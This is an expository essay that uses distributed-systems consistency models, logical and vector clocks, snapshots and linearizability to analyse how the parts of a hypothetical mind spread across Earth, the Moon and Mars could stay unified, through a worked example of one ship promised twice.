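# Consistency Models as a Vocabulary for the Unity of a Distributed Mind

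## Minds spread over several places: the terms needed

A distributed mind is a single agent whose thinking goes on in several places at once, each with its own memory and processing. No known agent spans planets in this way, but computer scientists have worked for decades on the closely related problem of keeping copies of the same data synchronized when the machines that hold them are far apart and messages between them arrive late or not at all. Their solutions are exact rules called consistency models. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) surveys more than 50 of them. By applying the same rules to beliefs, memories and intentions, we can ask precisely how far the parts of one mind may differ before it stops acting as a single agent.

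A mind might have three sites, on Earth, the Moon and Mars, and own one ship. At 12:00 the Earth site finds no promise on record and promises the ship to Ada. It sends word to Mars at once, but the message doesn't arrive until 12:10. At 12:04 the Mars site also finds no promise on record and promises the ship to Ben. The mind has now promised one ship to two people, although neither site reasoned badly or broke down.

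The example sets the one-way delay at 1.3 seconds between Earth and Moon and at 10 minutes between either of them and Mars. The lunar figure is close to the real one. Scripps News, in *Space Is So Big, Even Speed-Of-Light Messaging Can Seem Slow*, gives 2.7 seconds for the round trip during the Apollo landings. The delay to Mars varies widely, and 10 minutes is a round number within its range. The European Space Agency (ESA), in *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, and NASA both put that range at about 4 to 24 minutes, though the distances NASA quotes (35 million and 250 million miles) work out at about 3 and 22 minutes at the speed of light. McBrayer, Chai and Judd also computed a maximum of about 22 minutes in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*.

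Mars could avoid the double promise by asking Earth before every decision, but each answer would take 20 minutes. ESA says its controllers handle the same difficulty with the Mars Express orbiter by loading commands in advance and leaving the spacecraft a good deal of autonomy. A distant part of a mind would similarly need its own store that it can act on without asking, though that store can be out of date.

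### Sites, operations and histories

A *site* is one location of the spread-out mind, with its own storage and processing. Computer scientists call the copy of the data at a site a *replica*. An *operation* is a single read, which consults a stored item, or a single write, which changes it. The *message delay* is the time a message takes to get from one site to another.

A *history* is the record of all operations, together with what each read returned. Jepsen's *Consistency Models*, a reference guide from a group that tests distributed systems, assigns every operation a time on an imaginary, perfectly synchronised clock that no machine needs to have. Part of the ship's history, timed this way, is as follows.

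| Time | Site | Operation | Value read or written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Earth | read the holder of the promise | nobody |
| 12:00 | Earth | write the holder of the promise | Ada |
| 12:04 | Mars | read the holder of the promise | nobody |
| 12:04 | Mars | write the holder of the promise | Ben |
| 12:05 | Moon | read the holder of the promise | Ada |
| 12:05 | Mars | read the holder of the promise | Ben |

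The value that Mars read at 12:04 was *stale* because Earth had already replaced it. Staleness is a relation between stores and does not directly concern whether a value is true. If Earth had recorded a promise by mistake, the stale "nobody" on Mars would have been correct.

A *consistency model* is a rule that determines which histories a system may produce. Jepsen defines it as a set of histories, so a stronger model is a smaller set. The history in the table breaks the rule that every read must return the latest write made anywhere, and does so at the third line. It doesn't break a rule that only requires the sites to end with the same value once writing stops, because they may still come to agree later. We therefore can't say whether this mind is consistent until we specify the rule. The standard rules have formal definitions, which are given later.

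How strict a consistency rule must be depends on the item. *The Many Faces of Consistency* (Aguilera and Terry, 2016) contrasts two cases. When the owner of an internet domain changes its entry in the name system, some users may not see the change for hours, and engineers accept this. An airline assigning seats cannot accept such a delay, because two passengers could be given the same seat. A ship that the mind can promise only once needs a rule as strict as the airline's.

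*Consistency in 3D* (Shapiro, Saeida Ardekani and Petri, 2016) splits an update into two steps. The site where the update begins first reads its own copy, checks that the change is allowed and works out what the change is. It then sends the change to all the other sites. The ship's trouble starts because the first site can run the check only on its own copy. Earth's check that the ship was free succeeded at 12:00, but by the time the change arrived on Mars, the ship was no longer free there. The paper's example is a bank account whose balance must never fall below zero, and the ship is in effect such an account with a balance of one. If withdrawals can happen at several places without limit, no check against the local balance is safe, and the bank has to put at least some operations into one common order.

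In the cases above, the messages do arrive. A *partition* is a period in which messages between some sites get lost or wait without limit, and *Maxwait* (2026), a paper on coordinating time-sensitive systems, treats it as the special case in which the delay becomes infinite. The radio link between Earth and Mars comes close to this about every 26 months, when the Sun is between the two planets (a conjunction) and its interference disrupts the signal. Assuming that the link fails when Mars is within 2 degrees of the Sun as seen from Earth, McBrayer and colleagues found outages of 9 to 16 days for the conjunctions from 2034 to 2049. The most recent outage lasted from 29 December 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA to Resume Search for Missing Mars Orbiter*. Strictly speaking, such an outage is a long delay with a known end, but for a decision due within the hour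 it has the same effect as a partition.

NASA had already lost contact with its MAVEN orbiter when that conjunction began, and could resume its attempts to reach it only afterwards (NASA, 2026). During the conjunction, Earth heard nothing from MAVEN or from the working spacecraft. Similarly, a site of a distributed mind could not tell from silence alone whether its partner had broken down or was still thinking and acting out of reach.

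Engineers could remove the conjunction problem with a relay spacecraft. McBrayer and colleagues considered stationing one far ahead of or behind Earth on its orbit to send signals around the Sun. The detour would add about five minutes each way, and no relay can shorten the ordinary delay.

### Beliefs, memories and intentions as stored data

Applying these terms to a mind requires stipulating what each one means there. The stipulation makes the questions definite, but no proof about databases shows that minds work this way.

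A *belief* is a stored value, such as "the ship is free". A new value replaces the old one.

A *memory* is an entry in a log, such as "at 12:00, promised the ship to Ada". Later entries are added without erasing it. By 12:14 word of the promise to Ben has reached Earth and the Moon, and every site can hold the memory of both promises without conflict, since both happened. The beliefs about who is to have the ship still conflict, because each site can hold only one of them.

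An *intention* is a stored plan that other operations rely on. Once Earth has stored the plan to deliver the ship to Ada, it may hire a crew, book a dock and turn away another buyer. If a message from Mars later overwrites the plan, the crew is still hired and the dock is still booked, and the mind has to undo each separately. A stale intention can therefore do more damage than a stale belief that nothing else depends on.

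*Recall* is a read, and forming or revising an attitude is a write. A promise is also a write, but once Ada has heard it, it creates an expectation in her that lies outside the mind's stores. The mind can change its own plan in an instant, but later agreement among its sites will not remove her expectation.

### Three things called consistency

"Consistency" has several meanings within computer science, and another when people call a thinker consistent. Describing a distributed mind requires distinguishing three conditions: agreement between copies, the order in which the sites see changes, and the logical compatibility of what the sites store.

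Agreement between copies means that the sites hold the same values. Few systems can maintain this at every moment, so the usual aim is *convergence*. Pat Helland, in ACM Queue, quotes a definition under which copies that have received the same updates are in equivalent states. Copies that disagree need not lead to wrong answers. Aguilera and Terry describe three servers where each write goes to two of them and each read consults two, taking the newer value if they differ. One server may lag behind indefinitely, but every read still returns the newest value. The ship's mind could work like this, with Earth and the Moon up to date and Mars behind. Recall on Earth would take 2.6 seconds, the time to consult the Moon, and recall on Mars would take at least 20 minutes.

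Sites can also see changes in different orders. Word of Ada's promise reaches the Moon 1.3 seconds after noon, and word of Ben's reaches it at 12:14. Mars hears of Ben's first, at 12:04, and of Ada's at 12:10. If each site keeps whatever arrived last, Earth and the Moon end with Ben and Mars ends with Ada. All the messages have arrived, but Earth and Mars still disagree because they have only swapped positions. *Maxwait* states the general condition that inconsistency can arise when sites handle events in different orders and the result depends on the order. The sites can either adopt a common order or use a rule whose result does not depend on the order of arrival, such as keeping the promise with the earlier timestamp. Under that rule, all three end with Ada.

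Logical compatibility concerns whether the contents could all be true together or all be carried out. Suppose the sites merge their stores by keeping everything. All three then hold "Ada alone is to have the ship" and "Ben alone is to have the ship". The copies are identical, and the sites may even have put the changes in the same order, but each copy now contains a contradiction that no site had before the exchange.

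The opposite case, in which the copies differ but don't conflict, is harmless. For example, the copy on Earth may include the ship's fuel level while the copy on Mars has no record of it.

Aguilera and Terry instead distinguish state consistency, which constrains what the system stores, from operation consistency, which constrains what reads return. Their state consistency includes both agreement between copies and logical rules about the contents. That grouping is convenient for databases, but for minds it hides the case just described, in which copying succeeds and reasoning fails. They also point out that the correct state varies so much between applications that developers must work out the right properties for each system. A database enforces "one holder per ship" only if somebody has written that rule down. Similarly, a mind whose sites exchange messages perfectly would still have to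 notice that two of its beliefs conflict. People with a single brain often fail to notice such conflicts, and philosophers speak of *fragmentation* when conflicting bodies of belief guide different actions of one agent.

### Which unity of mind is at stake

Philosophers use "unity" in several senses too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised April 2025) gives a non-exhaustive list of ten. Its running example is Mary, who sits in her car at a red light, watches protesters cross the road and hears a song on the radio. Four of the senses are relevant to a mind with distant sites.

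- *Access unity*: the contents of her states are available to the same systems that use them. She can report both what she sees and what she hears, or reason from both.
- *Representational unity*: the contents are integrated. She has the sight and the song together and does not need to infer the combination from two separate reports.
- *Subject unity*: the states belong to one subject.
- *Phenomenal unity*: there is something it is like for her to see the protesters and hear the song at the same time.

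Consistency models apply first to access unity. They specify which writes a read at a given site must reflect, and under the translation this determines which contents are available there for reasoning, report and action. The encyclopedia defines access unity for conscious states, but most beliefs and memories are unused most of the time, so the translation stretches the term to cover stored contents. It also makes access unity measurable. Ada's promise is available on the Moon after 1.3 seconds and on Mars after 10 minutes, so this mind has access unity for a particular content, between particular sites, from a particular moment on.

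The other three kinds of unity need more than delivery. Mars may have both promises in its store without having combined them into the thought "I have promised the ship twice". In that case, access is complete but representational unity is missing. The example assumes subject unity. If Earth and Mars were two minds that shared a ship, the two promises would be a dispute between owners and not a sign of incoherence in either mind, and a history of reads and writes does not by itself settle how many minds there are. Consistency models do not address phenomenal unity at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that access, representational and subject unity apply coherently even to a zombie, a duplicate of Mary without any experience. The entry holds that these notions lose some of their philosophical interest when separated from experience, but it calls this a substantive thesis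 and does not defend it there. It also reports that some philosophers take a lack of access unity as evidence for a lack of phenomenal unity. An argument from stale stores to divided experience would need that step, which is a philosophical claim that no theorem about storage establishes.

Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the English version of a 2018 paper, is one of the few works to apply light delay and data-store theory to a single spread-out agent, and it moves between these kinds of unity within a few lines. Takahashi first notes that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond. He then cites integrated information theory, which ties unified experience to information shared by the parts of a system, and infers that decisions based on such experience must wait for light to cross the agent. An agent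 might try to avoid this delay by stationing copies of itself in advance, but copies that decide together have to replicate information. Here he invokes the CAP theorem, a result about what a data store can guarantee during a partition, though he words it loosely, as the claim that a system can have only two of three desirable properties. He concludes only that a distributed system has some upper limit on the response speed it can guarantee.

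The argument is an outline, with no worked model of such an agent. Its middle step depends on a contested theory of consciousness, but the limit set by distance does not. If a signal takes ten minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, the part of the agent on Mars cannot reason from a promise that the part on Earth made less than ten minutes ago, whatever either part experiences.

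## Ordering events without a shared clock

The times in the ship's history come from an imaginary clock that no site can read. Each site can record the order of its own steps, but it learns about other sites' steps only through messages. We can use these records to work out which decisions could have taken account of which others, but not what the whole mind believed at a given moment.

### Happened-before

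Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that needs no clock. An *event* here is a step of processing at one site, the sending of a message or the receipt of one. Lamport writes a → b for "a happened before b" and takes the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

1. If a and b occur at the same site and a comes first there, then a → b.
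2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of the same message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If no chain of local steps and messages leads from a to b, then a did not happen before b, even if a took place an hour earlier. Two different events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. Lamport says a → b means that a could have causally affected b. It may not have, since a site can receive a message and ignore it.

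Everything that follows uses seven events from the ship's story as its example. L stands for "lunar" because Moon and Mars both start with M.

| Event | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12:00 | Earth promises the ship to Ada and sends word to the Moon and Mars |
| L1 | 12:00:01.3 | The Moon receives word of the promise to Ada |
| M1 | 12:04 | Mars promises the ship to Ben and sends word to Earth and the Moon |
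| L2 | 12:05 | The Moon hires a crew to deliver the ship to Ada |
| M2 | 12:10 | Mars receives word of the promise to Ada |
| E2 | 12:14 | Earth receives word of the promise to Ben |
| L3 | 12:14 | The Moon receives word of the promise to Ben |

E1 happened before L1, and L1 before L2, so the promise to Ada happened before the hiring of the crew. The two promises, E1 and M1, are concurrent although the imaginary clock puts them four minutes apart.

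Concurrency is not transitive, as Schwarz and Mattern (1992) point out in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, so "concurrent" can't mean "at the same moment". In the example, E1 is concurrent with M1 and M1 with L1, yet E1 happened before L1. We therefore can't sort the mind's events into a series of shared moments by grouping the concurrent ones.

### Logical clocks

Lamport next gives each site a counter, which he calls a logical clock because it needs no timing mechanism. In its simplest form the algorithm has three steps:

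1. Every counter starts at zero, and a site adds one to its counter for each local event or sending.
2. Each message carries the number of the event that sent it.
3. On receiving a message, a site takes the larger of its own counter and the number in the message, adds one, and gives the result to the receipt.

E1 and M1 both get the number 1. L1 gets 2 and L2 gets 3. M2 and E2 each get 2, because in both cases the larger of the two values is 1. L3 gets 4, one more than the Moon's own 3.

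Every local step and every message raises the number, so it rises along any chain of them. If a → b, then a has the smaller number, which Lamport calls the Clock Condition. The converse is false. The promise to Ben (M1) has the number 1 and the Moon's receipt of the news about Ada (L1) has the number 2, but nothing had travelled from Mars to the Moon by then, so the promise cannot have influenced the receipt. By the imaginary clock, the promise came almost four minutes after the receipt. If a has a smaller number than b, we can conclude only that b did not influence a.

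Lamport explains why no way of assigning single numbers to events could match happened-before exactly. Concurrent events would need equal numbers. M1 is concurrent with both E1 and L1, so all three would have to share a number, but E1 → L1 requires E1 and L1 to have different numbers.

The numbers are still useful for reaching agreement. Lamport breaks ties with a fixed ranking of the sites, which produces a total order, where any two events have a definite sequence. If Earth ranks ahead of Mars, E1 precedes M1, and a rule that keeps the earlier promise gives the ship to Ada. If Mars ranks first, the same rule gives it to Ben. All the sites agree in either case, but their agreement rests on a convention and doesn't show who was promised the ship first.

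Lamport also uses the total order to share a resource that only one process may use at a time, and the mind could prevent the double promise the same way. A site that wants the ship sends a numbered request to all the others, which put it in a queue and acknowledge it. The site may go ahead once its request is first in its own queue and every other site has sent it a message with a later number (an equal number is enough if the requesting site ranks higher). Messages must also arrive in the order they were sent. Suppose Earth asks at 12:00 and Mars at 12:04, both with the number 1. Earth's request reaches Mars at 12:10 and goes ahead of Mars's own, so Mars waits. Earth has the Moon's acknowledgement within three seconds, but it can't promise the ship to Ada until 12:14, when Mars's request arrives as the first message from Mars.

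This takes fourteen minutes and needs every site to take part. As Lamport notes, the failure of a single process stops all the others.

### Vector clocks

A single counter mixes together what a site has done and what it has heard. Colin Fidge in 1988 and Friedemann Mattern in 1989 published clocks that keep a separate count for each site. Schwarz and Mattern trace similar devices to database work of the early 1980s, and report that several authors invented them without knowing of one another. Mattern's version works as follows:

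1. Each site keeps a vector, a list with one entry for every site. All the entries start at zero.
2. At each of its events, a site adds one to its own entry.
3. Each message carries the sender's vector, including the addition for the sending.
4. On receiving a message, a site adds one to its own entry and then, position by position, keeps the larger of its own value and the one in the message.

Fidge's *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering* uses a slightly different rule for receiving messages, so its vectors for the same history would differ. The table below follows Mattern and lists each vector's entries in the order Earth, Moon, Mars.

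| Event | How the site obtains the vector | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Earth raises its own entry | [1, 0, 0] |
| L1 | The Moon raises its entry to get [0, 1, 0] and combines it with [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 0] |
| M1 | Mars raises its own entry | [0, 0, 1] |
| L2 | The Moon raises its own entry | [1, 2, 0] |
| M2 | Mars raises its entry to get [0, 0, 2] and combines it with [1, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 2] |
| E2 | Earth raises its entry to get [2, 0, 0] and combines it with [0, 0, 1] | [2, 0, 1] |
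| L3 | The Moon raises its entry to get [1, 3, 0] and combines it with [0, 0, 1] | [1, 3, 1] |

One vector is smaller than another if none of its entries is larger and at least one is smaller. The promise to Ada has the vector [1, 0, 0], which is smaller than the hiring's vector, [1, 2, 0]. The promise to Ben has [0, 0, 1], which is larger than the hiring's vector in the last position and smaller in the other two. Neither of these two vectors is smaller than the other, so the promise to Ben and the hiring are concurrent.

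Schwarz and Mattern prove that a → b if and only if V(a) < V(b), where V(a) is the vector of a. Their proof uses the *causal history* of an event, meaning the event itself and everything that happened before it. Each entry of the vector counts the events of one site in that history. A history that includes a site's third event also includes its first and second, so the count is enough to identify them. If a → b, then b's history contains all of a's history as well as b, which a's history lacks, so V(a) < V(b). Conversely, if V(a) < V(b), then b's history contains all of a's history, including a itself. Since a and b are different events, a happened before b.

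Comparing a single entry is often enough. An event on Mars happened before an event elsewhere if the other event's Mars entry is at least as large as the Mars event's own. In a distributed mind, this check can distinguish a site that didn't know something from one that overlooked it. The hiring of the crew has a Mars entry of 0, so the Moon could not have known of the promise to Ben. If the Moon had hired the crew at 12:20, the entry would have been 1, and the mind could ask why the Moon had ignored news it had already received. Causal consistency is a consistency model that requires sites to respect this order. Version vectors, a closely related technique, help merge copies that have diverged.

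Vectors grow with the number of sites, so a mind with a million sites would have to attach a million numbers to each message. Charron-Bost (1991) showed in *Concerning the Size of Logical Clocks in Distributed Systems* that shorter vectors do not suffice in general, because a system of n sites can produce histories that need all n entries. The bound applies to the structure of the order, however the numbers are written down. In an earlier version, *Concerning the size of clocks* (1990), she observes that one can pack the whole vector into a single integer. That integer still has to encode the same n counts. If we assign the primes 2, 3 and 5 to Earth, the Moon and Mars, raise each prime to the power of its site's entry and multiply the results, E1 becomes 2, M1 becomes 5 and L2 becomes 2 × 3² = 18. Since 2 divides 18 and 5 does not, E1 happened before L2 and M1 did not.

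Particular histories can be much simpler than the worst case. According to Ward, in *On the Scalability of Monitoring and Debugging Distributed Computations*, the size needed depends on the *dimension* of the order, which he found in practice to be much smaller than the number of processes. The dimension is the smallest number of lists for which a → b exactly when a comes before b on every list. Two lists are enough for the seven events of the ship:

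- M1, E1, M2, E2, L1, L2, L3
- E1, L1, L2, M1, L3, E2, M2

E1 comes before L2 on both lists, but M1 comes before L2 on only one. We could draw up these lists only because we had the complete history, which a site lacks when it numbers its events as they occur. A very large mind might instead tolerate some errors. In *Plausible clocks*, Torres-Rojas and Ahamad (1999) propose clocks that stay the same size however many sites there are and order events with good but imperfect accuracy.

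### Light cones and synchronised clocks

Happened-before resembles the order of events in special relativity, where a precedes b for every observer if a signal no faster than light could travel from a to b. The events that such a signal could reach from a make up a's future *light cone*. If no such signal could travel between two events in either direction, their order depends on the observer's motion, and no observer's answer is more correct than another's.

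The two promises are an example of this. They are 4 minutes apart, but light takes 10 minutes to travel between the planets. According to special relativity, an observer flying from Earth towards Mars at more than 40 per cent of the speed of light would find that Mars promised the ship to Ben before Earth promised it to Ada.

Lamport draws the parallel himself, but notes that relativity considers messages that could be sent, while he considers only those that the processes do send. If one event happened before another in Lamport's sense, the light cones put them in the same order, because no message outruns light. The reverse does not hold. The Moon hired its crew at 12:05, and Earth heard about Ben at 12:14. A signal from the Moon could have reached Earth in 1.3 seconds, so all observers agree that the hiring came first. But the Moon sent no message, so under happened-before the two events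 are concurrent, with the vectors [1, 2, 0] and [2, 0, 1].

Relativity is also a smaller obstacle for a spread-out mind than the parallel suggests. Two sites at rest relative to each other can synchronise their clocks. One sends a signal, the other replies at once, and they assign the reply the time halfway between the sending and the return. Planets move relative to each other, but slowly compared with light. Observers who pass each other at 30 kilometres a second would disagree by about 0.06 seconds on which event on Mars is simultaneous with noon on Earth. But no signal can connect noon on Earth with any event on Mars between 11:50 and 12:10, and this 20-minute gap is a much bigger problem for the mind than the 0.06-second disagreement.

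Lamport introduced physical clocks because events can influence each other through channels outside the system. In his example, somebody makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The later request may get the lower number because the call was not one of the system's messages. A mind that acts in the world would face the same problem. Ada could radio a relative on Mars, who then asks the Mars site for a cabin on her ship. Earth's promise led to this request, but no message between the sites records the connection.

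Clocks that are accurate enough remove the problem. Let ε be the largest difference between the readings of any two clocks, κ the largest error in their rate, and μ a time shorter than any signal needs to pass between two sites, inside or outside the system. While a signal is on its way, the clock at its destination advances by more than (1 − κ)μ, and at the start it was behind the sender's clock by less than ε. An effect therefore always gets a later reading than its cause if

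ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ.

Lamport puts κ at about one in a million for ordinary crystal clocks. At that value, clocks that are farther apart can agree less closely, to within about 1.3 seconds for Earth and the Moon and about 10 minutes for Earth and Mars.

They can do much better than that. Lamport proves that if every link carries a message at least once every τ seconds, and the unpredictable part of the delay is below ξ, the clocks stay within roughly d(2κτ + ξ) of one another, where d is the largest number of links needed to get from one site to another. With direct links, one message a day and an uncertainty of 0.1 seconds, the three sites would agree to within about 0.3 seconds. His proof assumes Newtonian time and requires the receiver to know the minimum delay, which for sites on different planets means calculating the planets' positions. He says one must convert the readings to a chosen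 time coordinate when motion or gravity is not negligible.

A mind can therefore come close to having the imaginary clock. At 12:10, Mars could read the timestamp on Earth's message and see that Earth had promised the ship first, but it could not have known this at 12:04, when it made its own promise.

### What the mind believes "now"

Suppose somebody asks at 12:05 who, according to the mind, is to have the ship. With synchronised clocks, one way to answer is to list what each site holds at 12:05: Ada on Earth and the Moon, and Ben on Mars. The list is well defined once we choose a frame of reference, but no site can know the whole list at 12:05. Earth has to wait until 12:15 for the entry from Mars.

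We could also take the mind's beliefs to be whatever a particular site can draw on at that time. They would then differ between sites, since the current vector is [1, 0, 0] on Earth, [1, 2, 0] on the Moon and [0, 0, 1] on Mars. Schwarz and Mattern imagine an observer who hears of every event instantly, and whose vector at 12:05 would be [1, 2, 1]. They point out that a process's own vector is the best approximation to this it can get from within the system.

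A *consistent cut* can be defined without a clock and without giving any site special status. A cut takes the events of each site up to some point, which may differ from site to site. It is consistent if it also includes everything that happened before each of those events. A cut that includes M2 but not E1 is inconsistent, because Mars would have received word of a promise that Earth had not yet made. Fidge suggests thinking of the events as beads on lines, one line for each process. The beads can slide as long as they keep their order and every message still points forward in time. A straight line drawn across the diagram then marks a possible moment. The seven events have 36 cuts, of which 21 are consistent. On the imaginary clock, the mind passes through at most eight of those 21.

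In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport give an algorithm that a running system can use to record a consistent cut of itself. They compare this to several photographers taking pictures of a sky full of migrating birds, a scene that is too wide for one photograph and keeps moving. The algorithm uses a special message, the *marker*, and assumes that messages on each channel arrive in the order they were sent.

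1. Any site may start by recording its own state. Whenever a site has recorded its state, it sends a marker to each of the others before it sends them anything else.
2. A site that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so immediately. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty.
3. If the site has already recorded its state, it lists the messages that arrived on that channel after the recording and before the marker. These count as having been in transit.

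Suppose Earth starts a snapshot at 11:59. It records that nobody has a promise and sends out markers. The Moon receives its marker 1.3 seconds later and records the same. The marker for Mars arrives at 12:09, one minute ahead of the news about Ada. By then Mars has promised the ship to Ben. It records this and sends its own markers, which reach Earth and the Moon at 12:19. Both have received word of the promise to Ben since recording their own states, so each lists that message as in transit. All the other channels are empty.

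The assembled snapshot describes a mind that has promised the ship only to Ben, with two messages about him in transit, so a reader would see no conflict. It is a consistent cut containing only the event M1. But the mind was never in this state on the imaginary clock, because Earth had promised the ship to Ada four minutes before Mars promised it to Ben.

Chandy and Lamport present a similar case and ask what use a state is if it never occurred. They prove that the recorded state can be reached from the state in which the algorithm started, and that the state in which the algorithm ended can be reached from the recorded one. The proof reorders the actual events. Here the sequence begins E1, L1, M1. No message connects M1 with either earlier event, so we can swap it with L1 and then with E1. The new sequence, which begins M1, E1, L1, is also possible and has the same outcome, and it passes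 through the recorded state right after M1.

For the fast observer on the way to Mars, the promises took place in this rearranged order, so the recorded state did exist for a time. Other consistent cuts do not exist for any observer. One of them includes Earth's receipt of the news about Ben at 12:14 but leaves out the Moon's receipt of the news about Ada. A light signal sent from the Moon at that receipt could have reached Earth almost fourteen minutes before the news about Ben did, so every observer places the Moon's receipt first.

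Snapshots are reliable for *stable* properties, which stay true once they become true. Chandy and Lamport's examples include deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. If a stable property holds in the snapshot, it still holds when the algorithm ends, and if it does not hold in the snapshot, it did not hold at the start. "The mind has made two promises" is stable as long as no site erases its memories. The snapshot of the ship contains only one promise, so the mind had not yet made two at 11:59, but it may have made two by 12:19. Most beliefs and intentions are not stable, since a mind can give them up, so a single snapshot reveals very little about them.

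### Testing whether two attitudes were held together

Let p be the belief that the ship is free and q the intention to deliver it to Ada. The part of the mind on Mars holds p until 12:04, and the part on Earth holds q from 12:00 onwards. Does the mind hold p and q together?

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) replaces questions of this form with two that can be answered from the messages, as a way to find faults in distributed programs. A condition *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one order of events compatible with the messages. It *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every such order. We can apply both tests to the ship if we assume that each site forms its intention when it makes its promise, that Earth keeps its intention, and that Mars gives up the plan for Ben when it hears about Ada.

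| Claim | On the imaginary clock | Verdict from the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mars believed the ship was free while Earth intended it for Ada | True from 12:00 to 12:04 | Possibly |
| Earth believed the ship was free while Mars intended it for Ben | Never true | Possibly |
| Earth intended the ship for Ada while Mars intended it for Ben | True from 12:04 to 12:10 | Definitely |
| Earth believed the ship was free while Mars remembered Earth's promise to Ada | Never true | Not even possibly |

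The mind possibly held p and q together, but not definitely, because the messages are also consistent with Mars making its promise first and so giving up p before Earth formed q. "Earth believed the ship was free while Mars intended it for Ben" is also possible but not definite, although it never happened on the imaginary clock, because the two cases can't be distinguished from the messages alone.

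Earth forms its plan before sending word to Mars, and Mars gives up its plan for Ben only when it receives that word. Both intentions therefore exist just before the message arrives, whatever order we choose for the events. The messages alone are enough to show that the mind was at odds with itself, but not that it believed p while intending q.

The "definitely" test depends on communication, as Cooper and Marzullo acknowledge. If Earth and Mars had each adopted and dropped an attitude without exchanging any messages, we could always order the events so that the two periods didn't overlap, so the attitudes would not count as definitely coinciding. Checking can also take a lot of computation, because the number of global states to examine can grow as kⁿ, where n is the number of processes and k is the largest number of events in any of them. Three sites with a thousand events each could require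 examining about a billion states.

Roughly synchronised clocks can settle more cases. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* adds the verdict that a condition "definitely held in a specific global state", and finds that detection with real-time clocks takes fewer resources under reasonable assumptions. With clocks accurate to 0.3 seconds, the mind could confirm afterwards that Earth made its promise about four minutes before Mars did. It would then know that it had held p and q at the same time, and that Earth's belief that the ship was free had never coincided with the plan for Ben.

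All these verdicts concern the past. Cooper and Marzullo also define a test called *currently*, which detects conditions that still hold when the monitor reports them. This test may require some processes to stop, because a process that is about to make the condition false must first notify the monitor and wait for permission. If the monitor were on Earth, Mars would have to wait at least 20 minutes after asking before it could give up the belief that the ship is free.

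## The main consistency levels and what each would mean for a mind

Most of the standard consistency models require that the operations in a history can be arranged in a sequence where every read returns the value most recently written before it. Some models require a single sequence for the whole system, and others a separate one for each site. They also differ in how much of the original order the sequence has to keep. The comparisons with minds are again a translation.

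Three short histories are enough to separate the main levels.

| Name | Earth | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late news | writes "holder: Ada" at 12:00 | | reads "holder: nobody" at 12:04 |
| Swap | writes Ada, reads Ada, later reads Ben | | writes Ben, reads Ben, later reads Ada |
| Tunnel | writes "bridge: out" | reads "bridge: out", then writes "route: tunnel" | reads "route: tunnel", then reads "bridge: open" |

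The late news is the point in the ship's story just before Mars makes its own promise. The swap is how that story ends if each site keeps whatever arrived last. In the tunnel history, Earth learns from satellite images that a bridge on Mars is out, and the Moon plans a new route. Earth's message to Mars gets lost and Earth has to resend it, so the Moon's plan reaches Mars first.

### Linearizability

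An operation takes time. It starts when a site asks for it and ends when the site has the result. Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability*, call a history linearizable if we can arrange its operations in one sequence that meets three conditions:

1. The sequence contains the same operations with the same results, and keeps each site's own operations in their order.
2. Every read returns the value most recently written before it in the sequence.
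3. If one operation ended before another started, it also comes first in the sequence.

Each operation then appears to happen at a single instant between its start and its end, as if there were only one copy. The definition also covers queues and other stored objects, with the second condition adapted to what each object is supposed to do. An operation that never ended, perhaps because the site broke down, may be counted as having happened or left out, but once any site has read its effect, no later read may miss it.

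Linearizability rules out Mars's outdated read. Earth's write ended at 12:00, before Mars's read at 12:04, so the read should have returned "Ada". If Earth instead counts its write as finished only at 12:20, when confirmation arrives from Mars, then Mars's read happens during the write. Either operation may come first, and the history is linearizable. But if the Moon reads "Ada" at 12:03 and Mars reads "nobody" a minute later, the history is not linearizable even though the write is still under way, because the Moon's read shows that the promise had already taken effect.

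Because the third condition refers to real time, Jepsen points out, a system may be linearizable in one frame of reference and not in another. The late news is an example, because the fast observer on the way to Mars would place Mars's read before Earth's write and find nothing wrong. If Mars had read "nobody" at 12:11, when light from Earth could already have arrived, every observer would reject the history. According to Jepsen, many algorithms enforce the real-time order by sending messages, which makes the order the same for all observers.

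A linearizable mind would recall each belief as if from a single store, but distant sites would have to wait a long time for each other. Once one part has finished changing a belief, no other part can recall the old version. A part can still act on what it recalled earlier, so a site that read "nobody" at 11:59 might make a promise based on it at 12:05, even if the belief has changed since.

### Sequential consistency

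Lamport introduced sequential consistency in 1979. It keeps the first two conditions and drops the third, so the sequence must respect the order of operations at each site but not the real-time order between sites. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* describes this as a guarantee of ordering rather than recency.

The late news is sequentially consistent because we can place Mars's read before Earth's write. That would still be true if Mars had read "nobody" a year later, because sequential consistency sets no limit on the delay.

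The swap is not sequentially consistent. Earth read Ada and then Ben, so any single sequence must put the promise to Ada before the promise to Ben. Mars read Ben and then Ada, which requires the opposite order, so no single sequence can fit both sites' reads.

Every site in a sequentially consistent mind would go through the same changes of belief, though some would do so later than others. The sites can't detect the delay by using the store. Kaempfer's seminar slides, *Causal Memory*, say that the processes cannot tell that they are not using a single memory. However, someone outside the mind can detect the delay. For example, Ada's relative on Mars, having heard from her by radio, could ask the mind about the ship and be told that nobody has a promise.

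### Causal consistency

Hutto and Ahamad applied happened-before to shared memory in 1990. *Causal memory* (Neiger, Burns and colleagues, 1995) then formally defined a memory whose processes agree on the order of causally related operations. Its *causality order* works like happened-before, with reads in place of messages. A write precedes any read that returned its value. As in happened-before, operations within a process keep their local order, and if one operation precedes a second and the second precedes a third, the first precedes the third.

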